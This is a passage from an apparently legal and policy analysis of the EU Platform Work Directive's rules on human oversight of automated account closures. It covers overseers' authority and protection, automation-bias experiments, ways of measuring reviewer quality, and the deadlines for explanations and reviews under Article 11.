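The authority in Article 10(2) expressly includes "overriding automated decisions", which recital 47 calls a right. Overseers may be unable to use this power even if their job description grants it. EDPS (2025) lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide, and the means to override a system, among the common misconceptions about oversight. In one of the paper's examples, described by Simmons & Simmons, advisers could formally override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively.

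Access to evidence is part of authority because an overseer cannot responsibly reverse a decision without seeing what it was based on. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), another law firm's summary of the same paper, includes access to all the information needed to understand and evaluate a decision. The European data protection regulators' guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, quoted in the Spanish authority AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, likewise call for the overseer to consider all the relevant data. On a ride-hailing platform, the relevant data would include the route, the messages between driver and passenger, earlier complaints and the driver's own account.

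Overseers also need time. The Dutch authority warned in its consultation that time constraints and unclear interfaces can significantly affect the outcome, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. An inspector could compare the time an overseer spends on a file with the time needed to read it.

Overseers need software that lets them reverse a decision themselves, as well as the formal authority to do so. If an overseer has to send a request to engineers who take four days to answer, a courier may lose a weekend's earnings before the override takes effect. DLA Piper's summary of the EDPS checklist includes authority to override, suspend or disregard the system's output, but the Directive does not expressly give overseers the power to suspend a whole system. Article 10(2) gives them authority over automated decisions, while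 Article 10(3) makes the platform responsible for modifying or discontinuing a system. A sensible company would let its overseers pause a faulty rule for a few hours and require a senior manager to decide what happens afterwards.

Performance targets can deter even competent, well-trained overseers from using their authority to reverse decisions. According to Fox Rothschild, operators should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". A bonus that shrinks whenever an overseer reverses more than 5% of decisions clearly violates that principle. A target of 15 cases an hour can also discourage reversals. If it takes two minutes to confirm a decision and ten to reverse one and write down why, an overseer who reverses more than a quarter of decisions will miss the target. A platform could avoid this by allowing more time for reversals, or by judging the quality of a random selection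 of each overseer's files. Requiring a minimum number of reversals would be no better, because an overseer might then reinstate people without good reason.

### Protection from dismissal and punishment

When overseers do their job, Article 10(2) protects them from "dismissal or its equivalent", discipline and "other adverse treatment". "Its equivalent" probably covers a platform ending a freelance overseer's contract. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to cover a lost bonus or a move to the night shift, if the company imposed it because the overseer had reversed too many decisions. A platform may still dismiss an overseer for unrelated reasons, such as stealing. Recital 47 makes the link between the protection and the oversight work clearer by protecting people "for exercising their functions".

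An overseer dismissed for "poor productivity" after restoring 60 accounts might struggle to prove that restoring them was the real reason. Article 23 normally shifts the burden of proof to the platform when a courier presents evidence of retaliation, but it covers persons performing platform work, and an overseer in an office usually isn't one. Unless national law helps, the burden may stay with the overseer.

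The closest model in EU law is the data protection officer, whom many organisations must appoint under the GDPR to advise on and monitor their use of personal data. Article 38 of the GDPR bans the organisation from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing this work, much as the Directive does for overseers. It goes further than the Directive by also banning the organisation from instructing the officer on how to do the work, and by requiring the officer to report directly to the highest level of management. The officer may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interests. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice held that such a conflict can arise if the other duties involve determining the purposes and methods of data processing.

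The Directive has none of these additional guarantees. Article 10 does not prevent the manager who set the threshold for fraud alerts from also evaluating its effects, and it does not expressly ban instructions to overseers. But if the head of operations orders an overseer to uphold every closure during a busy month, the overseer no longer has authority to override decisions, so the platform breaches Article 10(2).

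Overseers can reverse a decision, while a data protection officer can only advise against it. This makes it risky for a small platform to give both jobs to one person. An officer who runs oversight of the fraud system and helps decide how it should work would later have to monitor whether that arrangement complied with the GDPR.

National law can give overseers additional protection. In *Leistritz*, a 2022 case about a German data protection officer, the Court of Justice accepted a national rule that required just cause for dismissal, even when the reason was unrelated to the officer's tasks, as long as the rule did not undermine the GDPR's aims. The Directive sets minimum requirements for the treatment of people who work through platforms, so a member state could probably adopt a similar rule for overseers.

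### Whether the person who closes an account must be qualified

The Directive requires competence, training and authority of overseers, under Article 10(2), and of the contact persons who explain decisions, under Article 11(1). Article 10(5), the human-only rule, requires only that "a human being" take the decision to close an account. Read literally, the Directive requires all three of the employee who explains a termination but not of the one who decides on it.

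A platform can make a reasonable case for the literal reading. Legislators used the same phrase in two neighbouring provisions but left it out of Article 10(5), which suggests the omission was deliberate. They also knew how to attach qualifications to individual decisions, as they did in the AI Act, adopted the same year. Its Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification, requires confirmation by two natural persons "with the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in a Council of Europe document. A company facing a large fine could also argue that it is entitled to know its duties from the text.

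Article 10(5) isn't expressly limited to cases involving software, so the literal reading also avoids an odd result. If the owner of a small delivery company sees a courier steal a customer's parcel and ends the contract that evening, there seems little point in asking whether the owner had training in automated systems.

The argument that the rule implicitly requires competence starts with the GDPR. If a decision under Article 10(5) must at least meet the GDPR's test for meaningful human involvement, the person who makes it needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

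Workers can also argue that Article 10(2) applies directly when software has flagged the account, because an employee who accepts or rejects the software's recommendation is arguably exercising oversight and so needs an overseer's qualifications. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), written for Europe's equality bodies, describes the rule on suspensions as a guarantee of "human oversight". But the summary is brief, and Article 10(2) refers to overseeing and evaluating the impact of decisions, which is not quite the same as making them.

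The stronger view lies between the two. The decision-maker must understand the case well enough to judge it and have real power to keep the account open, because otherwise no human is making the decision. Formal training of the kind Article 10(2) requires and protection from dismissal are harder to derive from the words "a human being". The lack of protection is the more serious gap, since an employee who refuses to close accounts may annoy a manager at least as much as one who writes a critical evaluation. Member states could close this gap by extending Article 10(2) to everyone who decides under Article 10(5).

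### A support agent and a reviewer

Suppose a ride-hailing company's software gives a driver a fraud score of 91 out of 100 because a 9-kilometre trip ended up being 14 kilometres. A support agent at an outside call centre sees the driver's name, the score and a recommendation to close the account. The agent can confirm the closure or pass the case on, and confirms the closure. A reviewer at the company later opens the trip record, sees that the passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy, and restores the account.

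| Requirement | Support agent | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "A human being", read literally | Met | Met |
| Meaningful human involvement under the GDPR | Not met: the agent cannot examine the case | Met only if the review comes before the closure |
| Competence | Of little use without evidence to judge | Met if the reviewer knows the system, the law and the work |
| Training | Depends on the call centre | Depends on the company |
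| Authority | Not met: no access to the evidence and no power to clear the driver | Met if the reviewer also has time and faces no penalty for reversals |

The agent may be as able as the reviewer, and could probably have made a proper decision with access to the trip record and the power to clear the driver. Better training would therefore achieve very little unless what agents can see and do also changes.

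The reviewer has nearly everything an overseer needs but saw the case only after the account was closed. If the agent's click was not a human decision, the company broke Article 10(5) when it closed the account, even if it later restored it. The company could avoid this breach by sending the case to the reviewer first and leaving the account open in the meantime.

Article 10(1) requires more than reviewing individual cases well. If pharmacy stops and road closures have produced 30 false alarms in a month, somebody must have the job of noticing the pattern and getting the fraud score corrected.

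### When an outside firm runs the system or supplies the staff

Recital 55 of the Directive states that a platform's obligations apply whether it manages its automated systems itself or uses an external service provider that processes data on its behalf. The recital covers outsourced systems but does not mention outside firms that supply people, like the call centres that carried out many of Foodinho's deactivations. But Article 10(2) requires the platform to provide qualified overseers and makes no exception for contractors, so the duty should also apply when an outside firm supplies the staff.

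A platform that buys its fraud software must be able to tell its overseers how the software works and how often it fails. This duty remains if the supplier withholds the error rates as a trade secret, and the platform can measure them itself by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged accounts.

Wray points out that under the GDPR, a company processing data on a platform's behalf must act under the platform's authority, and the platform must make sure the company operates lawfully. For outsourced overseers, the contract would also need to give them access to trip records, the power to reverse decisions, and training whenever the software changes. Payment terms matter too, because a call centre paid a fixed fee for each closed case loses money whenever an agent spends 20 minutes establishing that a driver is innocent.

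Protection from dismissal is hardest to secure when the overseer works for a contractor, such as a call centre. The platform might ask the call centre to take a troublesome agent off its account, and the call centre might then dismiss the agent for lack of other work. Article 10(2) protects the people whom the platform has charged with oversight, which can reasonably include a contractor's employees, but it does not specify whom such an agent should sue. National laws will have to make the protection effective against the call centre, the platform or both.

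## Whether human overseers catch the software's errors

An employee who has the whole file, enough time and the power to keep an account open may still accept a false accusation because software made it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on this bias to AI systems that check computer code, describes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss problems the machine did not flag.

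An employee who closes an honest courier's account after a false alarm makes an error of commission. The human-only rule protects such couriers only if employees usually avoid this error. Employees who see only flagged accounts cannot act on fraud that the software missed.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise helped a good deal, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms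 with wrong suggestions incorrectly. The bias persists with newer AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Recruiters with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to act as recruiters for 16 kinds of job, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, and the fifth plainly was not. Two of the qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. Other people had already rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias.

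Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When it always favoured one group for those jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them in some conditions.

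Because the four candidates were almost equally qualified, no single choice was clearly a mistake, and the bias was visible only across many choices. An employee who closes accounts one at a time would have the same difficulty noticing that a fraud model flags drivers from one ethnic group too often, since each file might look convincing. The Directive's periodic evaluation is better suited to finding such a pattern than any review of individual cases.

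Professionals were much less willing to follow software in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

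Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They chose the applicant the AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this weak influence changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

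Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Most participants would indeed have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices. Their data only partly support this, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

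The American and European results differ on how far people defer to software, perhaps because the American candidates were harder to tell apart. A recommendation can easily settle a choice between near-identical résumés, whereas the European applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview scores. People did not reliably give less weight to biased advice than to unbiased advice in either experiment. General scepticism about fraud alerts is therefore not enough on a platform, because the reviewer has to doubt the false alerts more than the true ones.

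### Reviewers with mistakes to find

Other experiments are more like checking a fraud alert, because the material contained errors that a careful reader could find. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those without this extra task. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics.

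These results suggest that having to explain a reversal in writing can discourage employees from reversing closures even when they have no hourly target, and that a bonus for accuracy might not offset this.

Some managers also check work differently depending on who they think produced it. In a 2026 experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, human resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that some managers were told an AI tool had produced the documents, others a colleague named Alex, and others an AI team member named Alex-3. The label made no significant difference overall. But among managers whose companies already treated AI agents as staff, those who reviewed Alex-3's documents checked them 16% less intensively than those who reviewed the tool's, and relied more on someone else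 to review the work again. This finding is weaker evidence because it comes from one subgroup, and it needs to be replicated.

Some platforms require two people to approve a closure, as Uber said it did in the Amsterdam case. If each employee expects the other to read the file carefully, two approvals may be little better than one. In the control group of Wiles's experiment, 98% of managers who escalated a review asked for another one when it cost nothing, but only 45% did when it was costly.

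### From the laboratory to a deactivation team

None of these participants was closing workers' accounts. Most of the American participants were not professional recruiters, and they spent about 25 minutes on the whole task. An employee who reads fraud files every day may learn that a certain alert is usually wrong when a road is closed. That employee may also have a target to meet and a manager who dislikes reversals, pressures that the experiments left out. The exact percentages therefore do not apply to platforms, whose review teams could do better or worse.

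The experiments are more useful for showing what can go wrong than how often it does. Extra work discouraged corrections in a simple task with a clear right answer, so it is unlikely to encourage them in a call centre. The mammogram study is less reliable for estimating how often reviewers fail, because its system was wrong 30% of the time just after a perfect run, a pattern real software may never follow.

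Researchers have good reason to use simulations, because real data is hard to obtain. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the American hiring study, told HCAMag that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive (*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Fraud files are also sensitive, since they contain personal data and reveal how a company detects cheating.

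Evidence from one real workplace is somewhat more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare call workers who used an algorithm's scores when deciding how to handle reports. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases. Many had done the job before the tool was introduced, so people who had always worked with the scores might have noticed fewer of the errors. A platform that replaces experienced investigators with new staff trained only on its alerts could lose this advantage.

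A call worker can compare the score with the report itself, but a support agent reviewing a deactivation may see only a fraud score and a recommendation, and so have nothing to check the software against. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who studies human oversight of algorithms, raised another difference when discussing banned e-mail accounts. He said reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases (interview quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

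Seattle's figures on reinstated drivers concern account closures directly, but they cover only what happened after drivers challenged a closure, so they don't show how many false alerts employees had already stopped. To find that out, an outside researcher would need the files on cases that staff cleared as well as those that ended in closure, and the platform controls both.

### What careful review would change

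Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 90 of the fraudulent accounts and 2% of the 9,900 honest ones. Although that error rate is low, 2% of 9,900 is 198, so 198 of the 288 flags are wrong. If the software closed every flagged account by itself, more than two honest workers would lose their accounts for each fraudster.

A careful reviewer clears 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly clears 10% of the correct ones, so about 40 honest workers and 81 fraudsters remain blocked. A reviewer who instead clears 5% of all flags, without distinguishing honest workers from fraudsters, leaves about 188 honest workers blocked, almost as many as with no reviewer.

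| Who decides on the 288 flags | Honest workers blocked | Fraudsters blocked | Flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 198 | 90 | 0% |
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 81 | 58% |
| Reviewer who clears 5% of everything | 188 | 86 | 5% |
| Reviewer who clears 58% at random | 83 | 38 | 58% |

The careful review takes 144 hours at 30 minutes a file, or about four weeks' work for one person, while the two-minute review takes under ten hours. The careful review keeps about 148 more honest workers from being locked out, but it also lets four or five more fraudsters keep their accounts. The extra 134 hours amount to roughly 54 minutes of staff time for each honest worker spared. If staff time costs €30 an hour, the company pays about €27 per worker, less than many couriers would lose if they were blocked for a few days.

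The example assumes that longer reviews are better, which is plausible but not certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that research on time pressure has produced mixed results.

### Why an override rate can mislead

The share of flags that reviewers overturn cannot by itself show that oversight is good. The careful reviewer and the one who decides at random both overturn 58% of flags, but the random one leaves twice as many honest workers blocked and clears more than half of the flagged fraudsters. Companies and regulators may still be tempted to use this share as a measure of oversight because it is easy to count.

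A low reversal rate is a clear warning sign only if someone knows how often the software is wrong. In the example, 69% of flags are false. A reviewer who overturns only 5%, or about 14 flags, leaves at least 184 honest workers blocked, even if all 14 reversals are correct.

The override rate should also fall as the software improves. If the software flagged only ten honest accounts along with the 90 fraudulent ones, the careful reviewer would clear eight of the honest accounts and again mistakenly clear nine of the fraudulent ones. The override rate would drop to 17%, and more than half the reversals would be errors.

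### Measuring whether reviewers really review

A platform can test its reviewers by slipping in files whose right answer it already knows, such as old cases in which the driver later proved the accusation false. The test needs both correct and mistaken flags, because otherwise a reviewer who clears every driver would get a perfect score. Ten mistaken flags are enough to detect a reviewer who approves nearly everything the software flags. A reviewer who clears 80% of wrongly flagged drivers would clear at least five of the ten more than 99% of the time, while one who clears 5% of all drivers, whether or not the flag is correct, would do so less than once in 10,000 attempts.

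*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting one wrong figure in some financial summaries and counting how many lines of the original accounts the reviewer looked up. Its results don't show how people behave, but a platform could use the same design and record whether an employee opened the trip map and the driver's reply before deciding. Such records can prove that nobody examined a file, but they can't prove that anybody thought about it, because an employee who knows this is being recorded can open every document without reading any.

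Another method measures the software's influence more directly. The reviewer records a decision before seeing the software's recommendation and a final decision afterwards, and the platform counts how often a correct first decision becomes a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this as a more precise way to isolate automation bias. A simple error rate also includes mistakes that have nothing to do with the software. The platform should also count how often the recommendation corrected a mistake, because otherwise it might remove a recommendation that does more good than harm.

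All these tests require agreement on the right answer. A platform can often establish whether a driver completed a trip, but it is much harder to say whether a passenger's complaint about rudeness justifies closing an account, or whether a ranking treats two groups fairly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is hard to show that automation bias influenced a decision when the correct outcome is disputed, and that expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now. In such cases, two trained people could judge the same files separately without seeing the software's recommendation. If they often disagree with each other, a regulator can learn very little from a disagreement with the software.

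A court could use these measurements when deciding whether human involvement was meaningful. Without them, it must rely largely on the company's description of its procedures. But good average results would not settle an individual driver's case, because even a careful team may have approved the closure of that driver's account without reading the file.

### What makes reviewers better

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. This is hard to arrange for account closures, because an employee who opens a file in the fraud queue already knows that the software flagged it. Hiding the score would conceal only how high it was. The platform could mix in some accounts that the software did not flag, so that employees could not tell from a file's presence in the queue that it had been flagged. Adding 100 such files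 to the 288 would take another 50 hours at the careful reviewer's pace, but it might uncover some fraud that the software missed.

Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on AI in medical education, likewise finds that people defer more to the AI as its answers get harder to check. A reviewer can't check an explanation that only mentions an "unusual route pattern", but can settle the matter in a minute if it includes a map of the route and the passenger's message asking to stop at a pharmacy.

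By the same reasoning, the screen should show evidence for keeping the account open as well as for closing it. This remedy is inferred from the research on checking, and its value would depend on where the evidence comes from. If the fraud software selects the evidence in the driver's favor, it may omit the same facts it missed when it flagged the account. The driver's reply would be a better source, if the company asks for one before deciding.

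Telling people about bias seems to achieve little. The European professionals received an explicit warning and still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. In the American hiring study, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes up to 13% more often. Wilson and colleagues present this as promising, but the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant.

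Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals interviewed after the European experiment complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

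A fraud team is more likely to learn that it cleared a fraudster than that it closed an honest driver's account. The fraud may continue and somebody will notice, whereas an honest driver disappears from the platform and the mistake may never come to light. Employees who learn only from the errors they hear about will gradually become too willing to close accounts. To correct this, the platform would have to re-examine a random sample of closures, including those that no driver challenged, and report the results to the employees who closed the accounts.

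Feedback will not solve a conflict of interest. The professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer who knows that the company wants fewer refund claims may close an account even when they understand that the flag is doubtful.

### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green thinks the requirement can make matters worse, because it creates a false sense of security and legitimises flawed tools. Governments can adopt a controversial algorithm and point to the human who supervises it, without fixing its underlying faults. The human's presence also helps agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm these tools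 cause.

The platform with 288 flags, for example, could truthfully announce that a person reviews every case, while its reviewers clear 5% of flags and 188 honest workers stay blocked. Halving the software's false alarm rate would keep 99 honest workers from being flagged at all. If the announcement satisfies regulators and journalists, the company has less reason to reduce false alarms.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. Green calls this institutional oversight because it puts the burden on the organisation rather than on the employee overseeing the algorithm.

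A platform could meet the evidence requirement by testing its reviewers before it uses a new fraud model. It would give them several hundred old cases with known outcomes and count how many false flags they caught. If the reviewers missed most of these, the company would have to improve the model, change the review or decide not to use the model. Democratic approval is harder to apply to a private company, although workers' representatives or a data protection authority could examine the results. The Directive requires an evaluation at least every two years, but it does not make a platform prove in advance that its reviewers catch errors.

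One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch errors, as the child-welfare workers did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses that finding to argue against complete automation. The finding is compatible with Green's proposal, because a team with such a record would pass the test, but it is evidence against the view that human oversight is hopeless in general.

A reply that is harder to answer is that platforms would probably keep their fraud software if the requirement were removed, and even the reviewer who clears 5% of all cases saves about ten honest workers from being blocked. Green's objection outweighs this benefit only if weak review delays repairs to the software that would otherwise be made. That depends on the regulator. Article 10(3) of the Directive can oblige a platform to change its software however many people review the results, so a regulator who enforces it need not accept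 human review as an excuse for leaving the software unchanged, though one with few staff might accept it anyway.

Most of the European professionals would have earned more by following either AI than by trusting their own judgment, so a platform that abandoned software because its reviewers were imperfect could make worse decisions. A fair test would compare software alone, people alone and the two together, and would count wrongly blocked workers separately from missed fraud.

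A small platform would struggle to produce such evidence from its own cases. At Foodinho's rate of blocks and deactivations, a company with 200 couriers would make about one such decision a day, and few would concern suspected fraud, so it might need years to collect several hundred cases with known outcomes. Several platforms could share a set of anonymised test files, or a regulator could supply one, but each company would still have to test its own staff with their usual screens and time limits.

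## Explanations, written reasons and review after a decision

Under Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, a platform that suspends or closes someone's account must give them written reasons, an explanation, a person to talk to and, on request, a review. The article covers only decisions that an automated decision-making system took or supported. If a manager ends a courier's contract after reading a restaurant's e-mail, and no software played any part, the courier has no rights under Article 11.

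### The written statement of reasons

The duty to send written reasons covers account closures, refusals to pay, decisions on someone's contractual status and any other decision affecting "the essential aspects" of the relationship, which would probably include a cut in the basic rate per delivery. The platform must send the reasons without undue delay, and no later than the date the decision takes effect. Because the final deadline is a date, not a time, a courier locked out at 9 a.m. might not learn why until the evening.

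The article does not list what the statement must contain. A reason such as "You breached our terms" is too vague for anyone to answer. Article 9 supports a stricter reading, because it obliges platforms to tell people in advance the grounds on which they close or restrict accounts. The statement should at least name one of those grounds and the facts behind it. For example, a courier accused of keeping three particular orders on 27 February can check the accusation against their own location history. If the platform relies on a ground missing from its own list, the courier can also challenge that.

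### The explanation and the contact person

The European Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)762* (2024), limited explanations to decisions that significantly affected working conditions. The adopted article dropped that limit, so a courier could ask why a single order went to someone else.

Article 11 does not specify who chooses between an oral and a written explanation. It requires platforms to give the explanation "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. A courier who might go to court has reason to ask for a written explanation, since what was said in a telephone call is hard to prove later.

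Recitals 8 and 49 refer to a "human contact person" with whom people can discuss the decision, but the article leaves out "human". A Council of the EU working paper, *Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), shows that Sweden wanted the word deleted from recital 8 to match the article, but legislators kept it. A platform would therefore struggle to argue that a chatbot is enough. The requirement that the contact person have "competence, training and authority" would also be odd if a chatbot qualified.

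The contact person needs less authority than an overseer, who must be able to override automated decisions. Article 11 requires only the authority necessary to discuss and clarify the decision. That has to include access to the file and permission to talk about it, because an agent who can only repeat the termination letter cannot clarify anything. It does not clearly include the power to reopen the account, so a courier who convinces the contact person may still have to request a review.

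### The request for review

Article 11 sets no time limit for requesting a review and does not require people to ask for an explanation first. The platform's written reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". If a courier sends a photograph of the parcel on the customer's doorstep, a reply that repeats the original accusation and ignores the photograph would not meet that standard. The article does not require the platform to reopen the account while it considers the request.

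Representatives may also request a review on someone's behalf, in accordance with national law or practice. Austria objected to this wording in June 2024 because it seemed to mean permanent representatives rather than anyone a worker had authorised for the case. Austria has no permanent representatives for the self-employed. The wording stayed, so a self-employed courier in Vienna may have to request a review without a representative.

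Article 11 of the Directive is headed "Human review", but its text gives a right to have "the digital labour platform" review the decision. The heading is still a good reason to require a person to do the review, and a reply that software wrote and nobody read would not be a real review. The campaign group Privacy International reads the Directive as requiring review by people with suitable resources, competence and authority, but Article 11 expressly requires competence and authority only of contact persons.

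Article 11 does not prevent the employee who suspended an account from also reviewing the suspension. Article 18 requires "impartial dispute resolution", but member states can provide that through courts, and it does not clearly govern a platform's internal review. The objection to letting the same person do both is that they would have to admit a mistake to reverse the suspension, and someone who trusted a misleading fraud score the first time may well trust it again. A small company can argue, however, that only one manager knows the case. Member states can require a different reviewer, since Article 26 permits rules more favourable to platform workers and Article 28 permits more specific data protection rules for everyone doing platform work.

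### Two deadlines that do not fit together

Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March, with immediate effect, and the courier requests a review on 10 March.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The platform adopts the suspension, which takes effect; written reasons are due |
| 10 March | The platform receives the request for review |
| 15 March | Last day to rectify the suspension if it was unlawful |
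| 24 March | Last day to reply to the request |

The platform has two weeks from receiving the request to reply, but Article 11(3) gives it two weeks from "the adoption of the decision" to correct an unlawful decision. Any correction of the suspension is therefore due nine days before the reply. If the courier had waited until 16 March to request a review, the deadline for correction would already have passed. The two deadlines coincide only if the courier requests a review on the day of the suspension.

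Notice periods make the mismatch worse. If the platform decides on 1 March to close an account on 20 March, it can wait until 20 March to send its reasons, five days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

The Commission's proposal did not have this problem, because it required correction "without delay" and set no fixed limit, and Recital 49 still sets none. The two-week limit was in the draft that member states checked in June 2024, and none commented on it. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2025), issued in February, corrected only the unfinished definition of representatives. Commentators have paid little attention to the mismatch. Equinet's *Platform Work Directive*, a summary for equality bodies, repeats the limit without comment.

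The paragraph refers to the decision "referred to in paragraph 1", which is the suspension. This wording weighs against any argument that "the decision" means the platform's decision on the review, which would give the platform until 7 April if it replied on 24 March.

The literal reading makes more sense if a platform must correct its unlawful decisions even when nobody complains, and has two weeks to find them. If it discovers on 24 March that the suspension was unlawful, it is already nine days late and must correct it at once, since missing a deadline does not end the duty. This is harsh on a platform that could not have known of the mistake until the courier sent new evidence on 20 March, and a court might take that into account when setting a penalty. National law could add a duty to correct the decision no later than the reply, but it could not postpone the 15 March deadline, because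 that would give people less protection than the Directive does.

The example also shows why a review cannot replace the initial human decision that Article 10(5) requires. The platform can reply on time and still leave the courier without work from 1 to 24 March, and a courier who never requests a review does not get one.

### Correction, compensation and repetition

The duty to correct applies only where a decision "infringes the rights" of the person concerned. If the platform confused two couriers, it has probably broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. But if a self-employed driver really was rude to a passenger, and the contract allows termination for that, termination may infringe none of the driver's rights, even if the driver thinks it far too harsh. The platform would then owe only a reasoned reply. Seattle's just-cause rule gives drivers more protection in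 such cases.

Article 11(3) requires the platform to offer compensation where correction "is not possible". On the better reading, a platform that reopens an account on 15 March still owes compensation for the two weeks of lost earnings, because reopening the account does not restore them. A platform might dispute this, but the courier can also rely on Article 18, which provides for compensation whenever a platform infringes rights under the Directive, whether or not it has since reopened the account.

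The platform must "in any event" take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, as it must when an evaluation finds an infringement. Because this duty also covers individual reviews, which it did not in the Commission's proposal, one successful complaint can oblige a platform to repair its software without waiting for the two-yearly evaluation. If a driver shows that the fraud score counted a stop requested by the passenger as a detour, the platform must take steps to prevent the same error on later trips.

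### National dismissal procedures

Article 11(4) preserves disciplinary and dismissal procedures under national law, collective agreements and practice. A French platform that employs its couriers must still invite them to an interview before dismissing them, and cannot substitute a later review for that interview.

National time limits also continue to run. In Germany, an employee normally has three weeks from receiving written notice of dismissal to challenge it in court. A courier who received that notice on 1 March would have to sue by 22 March. If the courier requested a review on 10 March, the reply could arrive on 24 March, two days after the deadline.

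### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their personal data and, after a solely automated decision, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

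The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a platform could tell a courier that with two fewer missed check-ins, their score would have stayed high enough for priority booking.

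A platform that obeys the human-only rule can reply that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the courier only to personal data, such as a fraud score, and not to an explanation of the decision. Article 11 of the Directive requires an explanation even when software only supported the decision. The Article 11 route is also quicker, because companies normally have a month to answer a GDPR request.

*Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, so narrowing the right of access in Article 15 could deprive workers of evidence.

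### When the platform pleads a trade secret

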